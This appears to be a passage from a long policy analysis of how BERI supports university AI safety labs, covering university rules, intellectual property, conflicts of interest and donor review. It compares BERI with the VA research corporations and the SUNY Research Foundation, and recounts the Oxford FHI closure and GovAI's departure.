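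BERI's model looks weakest on personal attention. As deputy, Cooper gave 35 percent of her time to university groups, which comes to about 730 hours in a full working year. That is about 24 hours each for 30 groups, or just over six for each of the 115 collaborations BERI has claimed. Other staff help, and many groups may need nothing for months, but a deputy with so many groups can't know each lab as well as the staff of an office beside a single institute can know theirs. Working with many groups does make BERI somewhat more secure, because it can lose one and still have a reason to exist.

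Serving many groups gives a charity less protection against the loss of a donor. Tallinn funds both BERI and ACS, and Open Philanthropy has funded BERI, GPI and CBAI. A professor who takes help from two charities to avoid depending on either may therefore still depend on a single donor.

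## University rules, responsibility and oversight

An engineer paid by BERI can skip UC's hiring procedure but may still work in UC's building, on its network and alongside its students. Some UC rules apply to anyone who does that, but others cover only the university's own employees or money. Where those rules don't apply, the lab depends on whatever BERI does instead.

### What the rules are for

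Most slow procedures exist because people have abused faster ones or easily could. Advertising a job lets strangers compete for work that a professor might otherwise give to a friend. *Project Management*, a guide for researchers at the University at Albany, part of the State University of New York (SUNY), includes a nepotism rule that bars employees from approving or recommending a relative's appointment, promotion or raise.

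Spending rules let a university account for money that others gave it. At Albany, researchers claiming a conference meal must attach an itemized receipt showing they bought no alcohol, and a lead researcher who travels on their own grant needs a supervisor's signature. Staff on federal grants certify how they divided their working time, and errors can lead to fines or lost funding for the university. These checks are tedious for honest researchers, but the university has to answer for thousands of claims.

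Other rules protect people affected by the research. UC Berkeley's research office has separate units for human-subjects protection, laboratory safety, conflicts of interest and research misconduct. If someone gets hurt or private data leaks, the university may face a lawsuit, and its records can help show that it took reasonable care.

UC's general standards of ethical conduct also apply when its employees work with outside organizations, such as when a Berkeley professor arranges help from BERI. *Compendium of Conflict of Interest and Related Policies* (Morodomi, 2024), a guide from UC's legal office, starts from these standards, which UC's governing board, the Regents, adopted for dealings "inside and outside the University".

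### What still applies when BERI pays

Whether a rule still applies depends mostly on what triggers it. BERI can avoid rules triggered by the use of UC's payroll or money, but not those triggered by the building, the research or the professor.

| Rule | What triggers it | With an engineer paid by BERI |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertising, pay scales, union contract | UC employment | Doesn't apply |
| UC purchasing rules | UC's money | Doesn't apply to what BERI buys |
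| Building access and network security | Use of UC's premises and systems | Applies |
| Human-subjects review | The research | Applies |
| Assignment of inventions | UC employment, facilities or funds | Usually applies on campus |
| Export control | The technology and who receives it | Applies to both UC and BERI |
| Disclosure of outside interests | The professor's role, and sometimes a visitor's | Applies to the professor |

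The engineer normally needs a university affiliation, such as visiting or guest status, to get a key card and a network account, and the university can attach conditions to that affiliation. Caltech's *Conflicts of Interest* (2025) requires visiting researchers to follow the same conflict policy as faculty and staff and to complete a disclosure. Berkeley Lab requires both affiliates and employees to sign an intellectual property form. A remote programmer who uses only a BERI laptop and public code may never need an affiliation, so the university has much less control over that person.

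Berkeley requires ethics review of research on people, regardless of who funds it. An AI safety lab needs that review if, for example, it recruits volunteers to talk to a chatbot and records their answers. If an engineer employed by BERI will handle the recordings, the lab has to include the engineer in its application. If the study is federally funded, BERI may also need an agreement to follow the federal rules or rely on Berkeley's reviewers, because its employee is working with the volunteers' data.

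Export-control law restricts who may receive certain technology, and showing a controlled design to a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as an export. Research that a lab intends to publish openly is mostly exempt. Hiring through BERI doesn't affect the exemption, but the lab could lose it by accepting a donor's limits on publication. The risk is small for ordinary AI safety software that the lab plans to put online.

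Professors also have to disclose some of their own outside interests. In California, a principal investigator who gets research money from a private sponsor may have to report financial ties to that sponsor on Form 700-U. According to the University of California's *Conflict of interest*, the university and a state commission keep a list of non-governmental funders whose support doesn't require the form. If BERI isn't on the list, a professor would normally file when BERI makes a research grant to UC. When BERI supplies an engineer directly, no research money reaches UC, so the professor may not have to file.

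Federal grant applications close part of that gap. The main US research agencies generally expect applicants to list their other research support, including staff paid by an outside organization. A professor with federal grants may therefore have to report the engineer, and the university's research office should then learn of the arrangement. A professor who relies entirely on private money does not have to make this federal disclosure.

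### One engineer in a Berkeley lab

In 2017, BERI proposed hiring engineers to help CHAI develop AI virtual assistant software. BERI's 2023 tax filing lists two machine learning engineers on its payroll, with base pay of $141,307 and $170,962 (Siviq), but not the labs where they worked.

Suppose BERI employs an engineer full time at CHAI to build an assistant that sorts volunteers' email. A professor there directs the work and, if unhappy with it, can stop assigning it but can't end the engineer's employment. If both organizations control the work closely enough, a court may treat both as employers, whatever their agreement calls them.

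Whether the engineer is an employee or a contractor affects who owns their code, as well as tax. Under US copyright law, an employer normally owns what an employee writes as part of the job, so BERI would own an employed engineer's code unless a contract provides otherwise. A contractor normally owns their code until they sign the rights over in writing.

Patent rights can belong to a different owner than the copyright. UC requires people who use its research facilities, including non-employees, to agree to assign their inventions to the university. Berkeley Lab similarly claims for the Regents all intellectual property that anyone develops with its facilities, resources or research funds. BERI could therefore own the copyright in a program while the Regents own an invention in it. A student who wrote another part might own the copyright in that part.

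The lab may not notice an ownership problem until a company asks to license the software. Emerson College says it must gather the rights from every contributor before it can pass them to an outside sponsor, and that collaborators and consultants it doesn't employ must sign separate agreements. The University of Oregon's *Interactions with Company Employees* warns staff that working with outsiders affects who owns patents and software copyright. CHAI and BERI could avoid most of these problems by agreeing on ownership before the engineer starts. Only the owners can grant an open-source license, which would let everyone use the finished software.

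A data breach would be harder to sort out. Suppose the engineer copies the volunteers' email to a personal laptop to fix a fault over the weekend, and a thief takes the laptop. California law generally requires the organization that owns certain personal data to notify the people affected if someone steals an unencrypted copy. An organization that only holds the data must alert the owner. UC would probably have to notify the volunteers, because its lab collected the data. The lab would also have to report the loss to Berkeley's ethics reviewers.

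Someone must then pay for lawyers, notices and any claims. When UC buys a service that involves private data, it can write security and insurance requirements into the contract. BERI's help is free, so there may be no purchase contract to put them in. BERI spent $13,959 on insurance in 2024, according to Siviq, and had less than $900,000 in unrestricted net assets at year's end, so a volunteer with a large claim would have good reason to sue UC as well as BERI.

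A harassment complaint could involve both BERI and UC from the start. If a UC postdoc harasses the engineer, BERI has duties as the engineer's employer, while UC's harassment policy covers the postdoc's conduct. Only UC can discipline the postdoc, but BERI can change the engineer's working arrangements or withdraw its help from the lab. If the engineer harasses a student, BERI can dismiss the engineer and UC can revoke the engineer's building access.

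BERI's public instructions fit the second case better. On its transparency page, BERI invites complaints about harassment by any "employee, contractor, board member, or other BERI representative". A professor fits this list only if BERI treats its collaborators as representatives. BERI would presumably still act on a complaint about a professor, since it prohibits all workplace harassment. But engineers should know before starting work which office would investigate such a complaint and whether UC and BERI would share evidence.

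BERI doesn't appear to publish its agreements with research groups. Its advertisement for a deputy director lists intellectual property, contractor agreements and "governance boundaries" among the job's concerns, so its staff know such questions arise. For a long placement, an agreement should require someone to close the engineer's university accounts when the job ends, because UC's personnel office won't do it automatically for a person it never hired.

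Much of this is unnecessary for an illustrator who draws two figures from home. The lab still needs the rights to the figures, but the illustrator doesn't handle private data or work in the lab's space. Requiring a long agreement for every small job would slow BERI down, and its speed is what makes its help useful.

### Conflicts of interest

A professor who helps raise money for BERI could be directing that money to their own lab. The university might never see a budget, since BERI would receive the money and pay the bills. The same people could then decide which lab needs help, find a donor and benefit from the spending.

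Critch has roles at a charity, a lab that the charity helps, and a major funder. On his website, he lists himself as BERI's president, a research scientist at CHAI for about one day a week, and a volunteer adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He also designed the fund's system for distributing donations.

BERI can reply that people near the research are the ones who know what it needs. Critch is unpaid at BERI. He lists his work there as about an hour a month in one place and about an hour a week elsewhere on the same page. At the fund, a team of recommenders assesses the applications, so his advisory role doesn't mean he chooses the grants. BERI reports that its conflict-of-interest policy requires yearly disclosures. For 2024 it reported no grants to related people. Charity Navigator, which rates US charities, records no loans to BERI's officers and no significant diversion of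 its assets.

A conflict-of-interest policy typically requires a director to disclose a conflict and stay out of the decision. BERI's board has three voting members, so if Critch stepped aside from a vote on CHAI, two directors could still decide.

BERI counts two of its three directors as independent. On a US charity's tax form, independence depends mainly on whether the charity pays directors or does business with them. An unpaid director can count as independent while working for a lab that the charity supports. Bernath was on BERI's payroll in 2024, so the two independent directors were probably Critch and Charles Jess Riedel, the treasurer.

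The board also can't vote on every laptop purchase or freelance contract. In BERI's first months, Critch was its executive director and vetted each task for its likely impact and for whether someone else would do it anyway. Cooper now runs BERI, so the everyday conflict of interest is smaller than it was in 2017. The next deputy will report to the board every quarter.

BERI's filings show a weakness in how it sets its leaders' pay. On its tax forms for 2023 and 2024, BERI answered "no" to the question of whether independent people had approved the chief executive's pay, using comparable salaries and keeping a record of the decision. Bernath's total pay of $160,308 in 2024 isn't by itself a sign of excess, but outsiders have to judge it without the usual record.

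BERI posts audited financial statements for 2017 and for 2020 to 2023. For 2019 it posts only reviewed statements, which involve fewer checks, and for 2018 it lists nothing. Its accounts therefore got less outside scrutiny in two years when it was giving away an unusually large amount. It spent $7.3 million over those years, much of it on grants funded by Tallinn. BERI probably broke no rule, because California generally requires an audit only when a charity's yearly revenue reaches $2 million, and BERI took in less than that both years.

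Cause IQ, a company that compiles data on US nonprofits, showed BERI's California charity registration as delinquent on 5 March 2025, with a notice that BERI "may not operate or solicit" for charitable purposes. A late form or fee can cause this, and the status can change as soon as the charity corrects the problem. The delinquency suggests that BERI's very small office may have fallen behind on paperwork that a university department would handle, not that money was missing.

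An audit tests whether accounts are accurate, but it wouldn't show whether CHAI received an engineer that another lab needed more. The best evidence would be a list of the requests BERI received and its reasons for accepting or refusing them. In 2017 BERI planned to keep such a list, along with a record of its contractors' hours, and to show both to funders in confidence. Critch wrote essays that year about "deserving trust", and he wanted to merit the trust institutions had placed in him (*Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*). Publishing the list without the researchers' names would let people outside his circle check whether he did.

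The reply to the objection is therefore only partly convincing. BERI's formal safeguards are normal for a small charity and could handle an obvious conflict of interest in a board vote. They are much weaker against the gradual favoring of familiar labs, which can happen without any improper payment and without the people involved noticing.

### Donors and gift review

When a donor gives directly to a university, university staff can check who the donor is and what the gift requires. They can refuse a gift that lets the donor control the results, or treat it as a sponsored award with a formal contract. A donor who gives to BERI avoids that review. If BERI uses the money to hire an engineer for one research question, the university may know about the engineer but not about the donor or the donor's conditions.

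Donors to universities also choose which subjects and people to fund, so some donor influence would remain without BERI. BERI legally controls its money, so it has the right to refuse improper conditions, and professors can turn down help that doesn't suit their research. There is no public evidence that a donor to BERI has changed a lab's findings.

Donors have influenced which work gets support. Founders Pledge's 2021 grant to BERI, for example, included money for two named researchers' work on AI governance, according to Grantable. A university could have accepted a gift for the same purpose, but its gift office would have examined the terms. In this case, BERI received the money and was the only body reviewing the terms.

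Even when a donor's money reaches the university, the university may know little about the donor. When BERI makes a grant to Berkeley, as it did in 2023, Berkeley's records would list BERI as the sponsor. A professor would therefore report any financial ties to BERI and might have no reason to mention the original donor.

BERI names donors only with their explicit permission and reports all other donations as a yearly total. For the donors it names, BERI's list can be more useful than tax records because it may identify the person who advised a donor-advised fund instead of the foundation that made the payment. The public copy of BERI's tax return leaves out donors' names, as is normal for a public charity, though the IRS receives them.

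MATS, formerly part of BERI, now publishes more detail about its funding. Its *Financial Transparency* gives the donor, any intermediary, the amount and the date of each listed gift. One entry shows $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), given through the National Philanthropic Trust on 23 July 2025. Another shows $450,000 from BERI.

BERI could ask large donors to accept the same treatment, though it would lose some who want privacy, perhaps for harmless reasons such as avoiding other fundraisers. Under a milder rule, BERI would tell the professor and the university, in confidence, who is paying for any long placement. That would restore much of the missing review without publishing anyone's name. The objection is currently stronger than BERI's reply for anonymous money, but weaker for grants that Open Philanthropy or the Survival and Flourishing Fund announces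 publicly.

### Staff protections

Outside hiring can also affect people who never work for BERI. A department that gets a programmer through a charity has less reason to create a permanent programming job. If enough departments did this, more of the university's work would fall outside its pay scales and union contracts.

Since 2019, the UC Regents have generally prohibited campuses from contracting out services that their own employees could provide. The policy probably doesn't cover BERI, because UC isn't buying anything from it. But the concern behind the policy still applies to a full-time BERI engineer who works alongside a UC engineer and does the same work.

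BERI argues in its defense that many of its jobs would otherwise not exist. No department would create a career position for ten hours of help a week over six months. BERI can also pay well, as the salaries of its two machine learning engineers show. This is a good answer for short and unusual jobs.

BERI's filings show little spending on benefits. Of the $1,513,517 it spent on employees in 2024, $919 went to pension contributions and $66,895 to other benefits (Siviq). It reported no pension contributions in 2023. High pay can make up for this, and some people may prefer the cash. But an employee who stays in a Berkeley lab for several years through BERI could miss a substantial part of the benefits UC gives its career staff. BERI could address this by limiting how long it fills a full-time role, or by offering comparable benefits after the first year.

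### The Veterans Affairs corporations

Public institutions in the United States used outside nonprofits for research long before BERI. In 1988 Congress allowed Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals to set up nonprofit research corporations. Many VA doctors also do research, and the hospitals needed a flexible way to receive and spend money from other agencies, companies and charities. The corporations can hire staff and buy equipment for approved research.

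Congress gave Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals a direct role in running the nonprofit corporations that support their research. The hospital's director sits on the corporation's board, along with at least two members from outside the federal government. The VA must approve research even if the corporation pays for it. The larger corporations must have an outside audit every year, and all of them report to the VA.

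One of them, the East Bay Institute for Research and Education (EBIRE), serves researchers in northern California. Its stated aims sound much like BERI's. In EBIRE's *Our Priorities*, the board's first priority is customer service to investigators, defined partly as prompt answers and efficient payment.

EBIRE charges 27 percent overhead on federal awards, with an increase to 40 percent pending, and 40 percent on other grants. The 40 percent rate matches Berkeley's rate for sponsored activities other than research. The overhead pays for administrative wages, insurance, tax reports, audits and the registrations EBIRE needs for federal grants, including a formal assurance about protecting human subjects. An outside nonprofit's costs will rise as it takes on more of a university's duties.

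The corporations had hospital directors on their boards and a legal duty to report, but a 2008 audit by the VA's inspector general found that the department's oversight of them was too weak and that they needed better controls over money, equipment and conflicts of interest. Congress revised the law in 2010. The audit is a useful warning for BERI's collaborations because it shows that close legal ties don't guarantee good supervision.

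### The Research Foundation for SUNY

New York's state education board chartered the Research Foundation for the State University of New York (SUNY) as a private nonprofit corporation in 1951. This single large nonprofit administers outside research money for SUNY's campuses, so that grant staff and purchases don't have to go through the state's payroll and purchasing systems. SUNY officials sit on its board.

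At the University at Albany, the foundation employs people who work on grants, and lead researchers can automatically approve spending from their own foundation accounts. The foundation and the state keep separate books and can't move costs from one to the other. When a professor on the state's payroll works on a foundation grant, the foundation repays the state for that part of the salary.

The separation brought new procedures. A researcher who needs a contractor must get the foundation's approval before the person starts, and jobs worth $10,000 or more need a formal agreement. Researchers must submit a form for travel advances at least two weeks ahead. Albany's grants office can also reject an appointment that might lead to a bad audit finding. A lab that wants an assistant within two days might have as much trouble at Albany as at Berkeley.

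| | VA corporations | SUNY Research Foundation | BERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress, 1988 | State charter, 1951 | Ordinary charity, 2017 |
| Institution's role | Hospital director on the board | SUNY officials on the board | No university officials on the board |
| Whom it serves | Researchers at its VA hospital or hospitals | SUNY campuses | Selected groups at several universities |
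| Main tasks | Grants, staff, purchases | Grants, staff, purchases | Staff, purchases, flexible funds |

A VA corporation works more like BERI day to day, since it is fairly small and treats researchers as customers. The SUNY foundation is more like a university's main grants office. The most important difference for oversight is that, unlike with BERI, the institution helps govern the nonprofit in both cases. Both show that a public institution can put research staff on a separate payroll and still supervise the arrangement. They are much weaker evidence that this is safe when the university has no seat on the nonprofit's board and no right to inspect its accounts.

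BERI couldn't easily copy the older model of giving universities board seats, because its main program includes at least seven universities and its board would grow to several times its present size. A university could get most of the benefit from a short standing agreement requiring BERI to notify it of long placements and give it access to the relevant records. The university would then know who was working in its labs, and the professor would keep the quick payments.

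### The effect on university reform

Workarounds can also protect a bad system from complaints. Professors with generous donors may be the people a dean would listen to. If BERI solves their problems, everyone else loses useful allies in pushing for change and still has to use the old purchasing form.

BERI is probably too small to have much of this effect today. In 2024 its main program spent an average of about $533,000 per university, and few deans would change a campus-wide hiring system to keep that much spending in-house. Universities can also improve without losing labs to an outside charity. UC Davis shortened its hiring time, though it had fewer jobs to fill. But complaints don't always lead to reform, as the long conflict between Oxford and its Future of Humanity Institute shows.

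New York's experience makes the objection stronger in the long run. The Research Foundation began as a way to avoid state administration, and after 75 years it still exists, with its own forms and approvals alongside the state's. Without the foundation, New York might have reformed its state systems, or its researchers might have waited longer.

Each request a lab sends BERI shows something that doesn't work well at its university, and this information could help universities improve. If ten Berkeley labs asked BERI to pay the same software company, the campus could approve that company once for all of them. BERI planned to log its requests from the beginning, so it could send each university a yearly summary without asking researchers for more information.

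## The Future of Humanity Institute and the choice to leave a university

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) studied dangers to humanity's long-term future, including AI, for 19 years. It had generous donors and, for some of that time, help from BERI. Its largest team left in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit. FHI stayed at Oxford, which closed it in 2024 after years of friction between FHI and the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged.

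### Growth inside the faculty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with three years of funding from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, wrote the fullest inside account, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). He warned that it would "not be unbiased, nor complete" and that former colleagues would emphasize different things.

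At first FHI had three paid researchers besides Bostrom, and it took on some less relevant projects to pay the bills. Its income rose after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, his 2014 bestseller on the dangers of AI that far surpasses human abilities. FHI then added teams on AI governance and biological risks, a two-year program for young researchers, and scholarships for Oxford doctoral students. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff.

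Much of this growth relied on Open Philanthropy, which gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and promised up to £13.3 million in a second grant in 2018. It committed £6 million of that grant at the start, with the rest meant for recruiting staff, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). The second grant was the largest donation in the faculty's history.

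A large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent, though Sandberg doesn't give the amount. He blames the faculty, which had few administrators to handle hiring and later froze hiring altogether. Since up to £7.3 million depended on recruitment, some of the money may never have reached Oxford.

FHI also had trouble with much smaller sums. After both the funder and the university had approved a small grant, getting it into FHI's account at the faculty once took 308 emails. One of FHI's administrators jokingly named this amount of work "the Oxford", which is almost 26 hours at five minutes an email. Sandberg doesn't say how large the grant was or what the emails were about, and people probably remembered the case because it was unusually bad.

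### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. The journalist Tom Ough, who interviewed many former staff for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, dates the hiring freeze to late that year and reports that FHI could sometimes negotiate exceptions.

FHI's employment policy made the freeze more damaging. Because it was almost impossible to dismiss anyone at Oxford, FHI hired people for two or three years and then decided whether to keep them. Sandberg estimates it offered an extension to about 30 percent. At that rate, a group of 40 that can't replace anyone shrinks to about 12 within three years. This is a rough guide, since some senior staff stayed much longer and FHI won some exceptions, but it shows how a freeze could nearly empty the institute without any dismissals.

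The AI governance team left in 2021. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the program for young researchers, resigned that August. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior administrative jobs and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left in June 2022. By then FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level, according to Ough. The faculty sent a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of Singh's hours.

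In January 2023 Bostrom published an email with racist remarks that he had written in 1996, and apologized for it. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and he could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. His staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but the university reportedly refused to discuss this with anyone except the director. In August the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and accepted that his apology was sincere.

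In late 2023, the faculty announced it would not renew the remaining contracts at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who needed him to return his computer. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty.

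### The university's side

Oxford has said very little in public about the closure. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures" for its research and had decided to close FHI after such a review. The university called the decision "difficult" and thanked the researchers in a statement to the student newspaper Cherwell, published in *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*. Oxford gave no specific reason in either statement.

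Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. He had asked whether the 1996 email played a part, and the university said it had not. Oxford has not contradicted his account. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment.

The stated reason is plausible. According to Ough, FHI had become larger than the faculty, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. The faculty was used to replacing one philosophy teacher with another, perhaps decades later, while FHI wanted to hire engineers and biologists for two years.

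Former FHI staff have made some of the same criticisms as the faculty. Sandberg admits that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to build a stable relationship with its faculty. He adds that it made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

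Many of the known offenses were small. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and traveled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. Other problems were more serious. In his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which only annoyed the university, according to staff.

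Every former employee Ough interviewed believed that the faculty and university intended the freeze and related measures to throttle FHI. The faculty wasn't opposed to AI research or large donations in general. According to *Institute for Ethics in AI*, from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, the faculty launched another center in February 2021, during the freeze, with money from the financier Stephen Schwarzman. Perhaps the faculty objected to FHI in particular, or perhaps the new institute took up administrative time that FHI needed.

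Oxford does not appear to have said publicly why it imposed the freeze, what conditions would have ended it, or why the faculty let the last contracts expire. Better manners would probably have helped FHI, but without this information we can't know whether they would have saved it.

### What BERI did for the institute

FHI was interested in BERI from the start. In its 2017 proposal to Open Philanthropy, BERI said it was developing a few small projects with FHI. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then FHI's director of research, hoped that Oxford would benefit as BERI grew. BERI's *Mission* (2021) named FHI as a collaborator.

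The best evidence of the size of this support is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), a list of recommended grants. The fund recommended $495,000 for BERI's collaboration with FHI, with $478,000 from Jaan Tallinn and the rest from another technology entrepreneur, Jed McCaleb. It also recommended $347,000 for BERI's collaboration at Stanford and $37,000 for the one at Cambridge.

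BERI was also to receive $17,000 for FHI's AI governance team and $253,000 for Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart, two researchers who worked with the team. This brings the total to $765,000. The fund warned that donors might not complete every grant. Founders Pledge's 2021 grant to BERI covered FHI and the same two researchers, according to Grantable, so it may include some of this money.

The recommendations came while the faculty was blocking FHI's fundraising, and BERI gave donors a way around the block. But this may not be why they used it, since donors also used BERI for groups that faced no known block. In the same round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk both through BERI and through a charity that raises money for the university.

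BERI doesn't appear to have published a list of what it bought or whom it hired for FHI. Judging by its usual services, it probably paid for contractors, software, equipment and travel. At the salaries BERI later paid its two machine learning engineers, $495,000 would employ about three engineers for a year, which is substantial help but couldn't replace most of a 40-person institute.

### The limits of outside help

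FHI's problems ranged from a forgotten phone contract to the loss of every job at the institute. For each problem, the table compares what a charity like BERI could do with what only Oxford could do. It lists what was possible in principle, and BERI may not have tried all of it.

| Problem at FHI | What an outside charity could do | What only Oxford could do |
|---|---|---|
| A guest's SIM card | Buy it and pay the bill | Nothing needed |
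| A small grant stuck for 308 emails | Receive the donor's next grant instead | Release the money it already held |
| A short contract for a programmer | Sign the contract and pay the wage | Provide a university account or desk |
| The fundraising freeze | Accept new donations for work with FHI | Accept donations to the university |
| The hiring freeze | Employ some assistants and engineers | Appoint researchers to Oxford posts |
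| The end of staff contracts | Offer former staff other work | Renew their posts |

One FHI project during the pandemic seems like an ideal case for a support nonprofit. Jan Kulveit, who had founded Epistea in Prague, led a COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI. A donor offered to pay for an expansion that would produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. But it was too difficult for the university to accept the money, partly because the project needed outside software engineers. The expansion never happened, according to Ough.

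BERI could in principle have accepted the donation and hired the engineers while Kulveit kept his job at FHI. It isn't public whether anyone asked BERI or why the project didn't take this route. Speed would have mattered, since forecasts of a second wave are of little use once it arrives. Oxford would still have had a say in how much working time Kulveit spent on the project.

A charity is much less useful when the university has the power to refuse. BERI's staff could have written some of the 308 emails, but they couldn't have approved anything on the faculty's behalf or withdrawn FHI's unspent grant from Oxford. If FHI had replaced dozens of departing researchers with BERI employees, the faculty could have denied the new employees desks, accounts and visitor status. It might also have seen the arrangement as a way to evade the freeze, which would have worsened relations.

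BERI's help also depends on someone in the group being able to ask for it. While Bostrom was suspended, he couldn't make requests on FHI's behalf. His colleagues could presumably still have asked for small purchases, but not for a plan to save the institute. Outside support works well when a university is willing but slow, and by 2023 Oxford no longer seemed willing.

### The AI governance team leaves

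The political scientist Allan Dafoe came to FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program, which studied how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. It became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018. Sandberg writes that the team left in 2021 "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" imposed by the faculty's administration.

In its 2021 announcement, GovAI gave a different immediate cause. Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI company. The university wouldn't let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford center depended on his status there, so GovAI chose to become an independent nonprofit. It had already considered setting one up, partly because of the "much lower administrative overhead", and most of its members worked outside Oxford.

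These accounts are compatible, since bureaucracy made independence attractive and Dafoe's new job forced a decision. The sources also had different reasons for their emphasis. GovAI had reason to be tactful because several FHI researchers still needed Oxford's approval to work with the new organization, while Sandberg wrote as his institute was closing.

The Centre for Effective Altruism was GovAI's temporary fiscal sponsor, according to GovAI's relaunch announcement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) shows that the charity was also due to get $591,000 from Tallinn for GovAI. Trager and Barnhart joined GovAI's core team, so the money intended for them through BERI may have supported them during the move.

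After leaving the faculty's payroll, GovAI's team still worked in the same building as FHI, and its acting director, Ben Garfinkel, was still an FHI research fellow. The team therefore did not immediately lose its Oxford colleagues.

Leaving meant GovAI had to handle conflicts of interest itself. It first planned for Dafoe to co-lead the organization while working at DeepMind. A commenter on GovAI's announcement objected that a DeepMind employee would then be leading research on how governments should regulate companies like DeepMind. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict would stay out of the relevant decision. It also planned a board without a majority from industry, government policy or academia. By the relaunch, Garfinkel was in charge and Dafoe had an advisory role as president, which reduced the conflict but didn't remove it.

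### Staying compared with leaving

FHI's senior staff also considered leaving. They discussed making FHI independent, joining one of Oxford's colleges or moving to the physics faculty. But they valued their association with Oxford, and none of the plans succeeded. Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

GovAI did better than FHI after 2021, but the two are hard to compare. GovAI left Oxford as a young team with willing donors and a reputation it had built there, while FHI was trying to recover from the loss of many staff and, later, from Bostrom's suspension. FHI also had some of BERI's help during these years, so its failure is better evidence of the limits of such help than of its value to a lab on good terms with its university.

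Access to students is the strongest reason to stay. FHI's scholarships attracted doctoral students in subjects from law and engineering to zoology, who could work on its research while earning an Oxford degree. When it relaunched, GovAI offered three-month summer fellowships for people early in their careers. These are a good way to find and train new researchers, but they don't lead to a degree. A lab that stays and uses BERI keeps its access to students if the university lets it recruit. During the freeze, FHI couldn't admit new people to its program for young researchers.

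GovAI seems to have lost little academic standing by leaving. It says its researchers have published in *Science*, in the political science journal *International Organization* and at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. But many of its members had posts at other universities, and the group already had a reputation from its time at Oxford. An unknown team that gave up its university affiliation would probably find it harder to get the same attention.

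Leaving helps most with hiring. GovAI relaunched with a core team of ten and was already advertising for a chief of staff and research fellows. FHI, in the same building, had to negotiate exceptions to its hiring freeze and fit new employees into Oxford's pay structure. Sandberg complains that it also couldn't hire people without a conventional academic background. GovAI could set its own pay and requirements, but no published measure shows how quickly it filled its jobs. It also had to set up an organization and form a board first, so a lab that needs a programmer next week would do better to ask BERI.

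An independent group avoids university overhead but has to pay for its own office, accounting, payroll and insurance. One of GovAI's ten core members was an operations manager, and the new chief of staff was to take over many of the director's duties. If these costs came to $300,000 a year, they would equal an overhead rate of 10 percent for a group that spends $3 million on research and 60 percent for one that spends $500,000. The second rate is almost the same as Berkeley's full research rate. A small lab would therefore usually save more by staying at its university and moving some of its spending to a charity that works for free.

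Neither route offers secure funding. By July 2022 GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. About four-fifths came from Open Philanthropy, so losing that donor would have endangered most of GovAI's jobs.

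FHI depended on the same donor, and its staff were on short contracts, so belonging to a university gave them little extra protection. FHI had plenty of money but couldn't spend it. Sandberg concluded that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. BERI can keep part of a lab's money outside the faculty's control, but it also relies heavily on Tallinn and Open Philanthropy.

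A professor who has a permanent post and doctoral students, and who needs extra help only occasionally, has little reason to leave the university if BERI can provide that help. Independence makes more sense for a group like GovAI, which had several full-time researchers, many members based elsewhere and a donor willing to pay for an office. Such a group should decide whether to leave while it still has its staff and the university's goodwill, because it may have few people left to move once contracts start to expire.

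A group can also look for a more suitable department or school within the same university. Toby Ord, one of FHI's senior researchers, went on to study AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. Open Philanthropy later recommended a $35,000 grant to BERI for research at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. So researchers could still work on AI governance at Oxford with BERI's help, outside the faculty that had housed FHI.

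## Evidence on whether the support helps

In January 2022, BERI asked 58 people, at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations, what would have happened to their projects without its help. Twenty-eight replied anonymously. On average, they said 35 percent of the projects BERI had helped would probably not have happened otherwise, and another 54 percent would have happened more slowly or taken more of their own time or effort. They said BERI had made 1 percent of projects slower or more difficult.

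BERI does not appear to have published a later survey, so these figures are still the most direct evidence on whether its support helps. They date from when BERI was much smaller than it is today. By January 2024 it was working with 37 university groups, according to *BERI's 2024 Goals and Predictions*.

### How the averages work

The 1 percent figure comes from one respondent, who said that BERI had hindered 20 percent of their projects. The other 22 people who answered the question said it had hindered none, so the average was 0.9 percent. Five respondents skipped the question.

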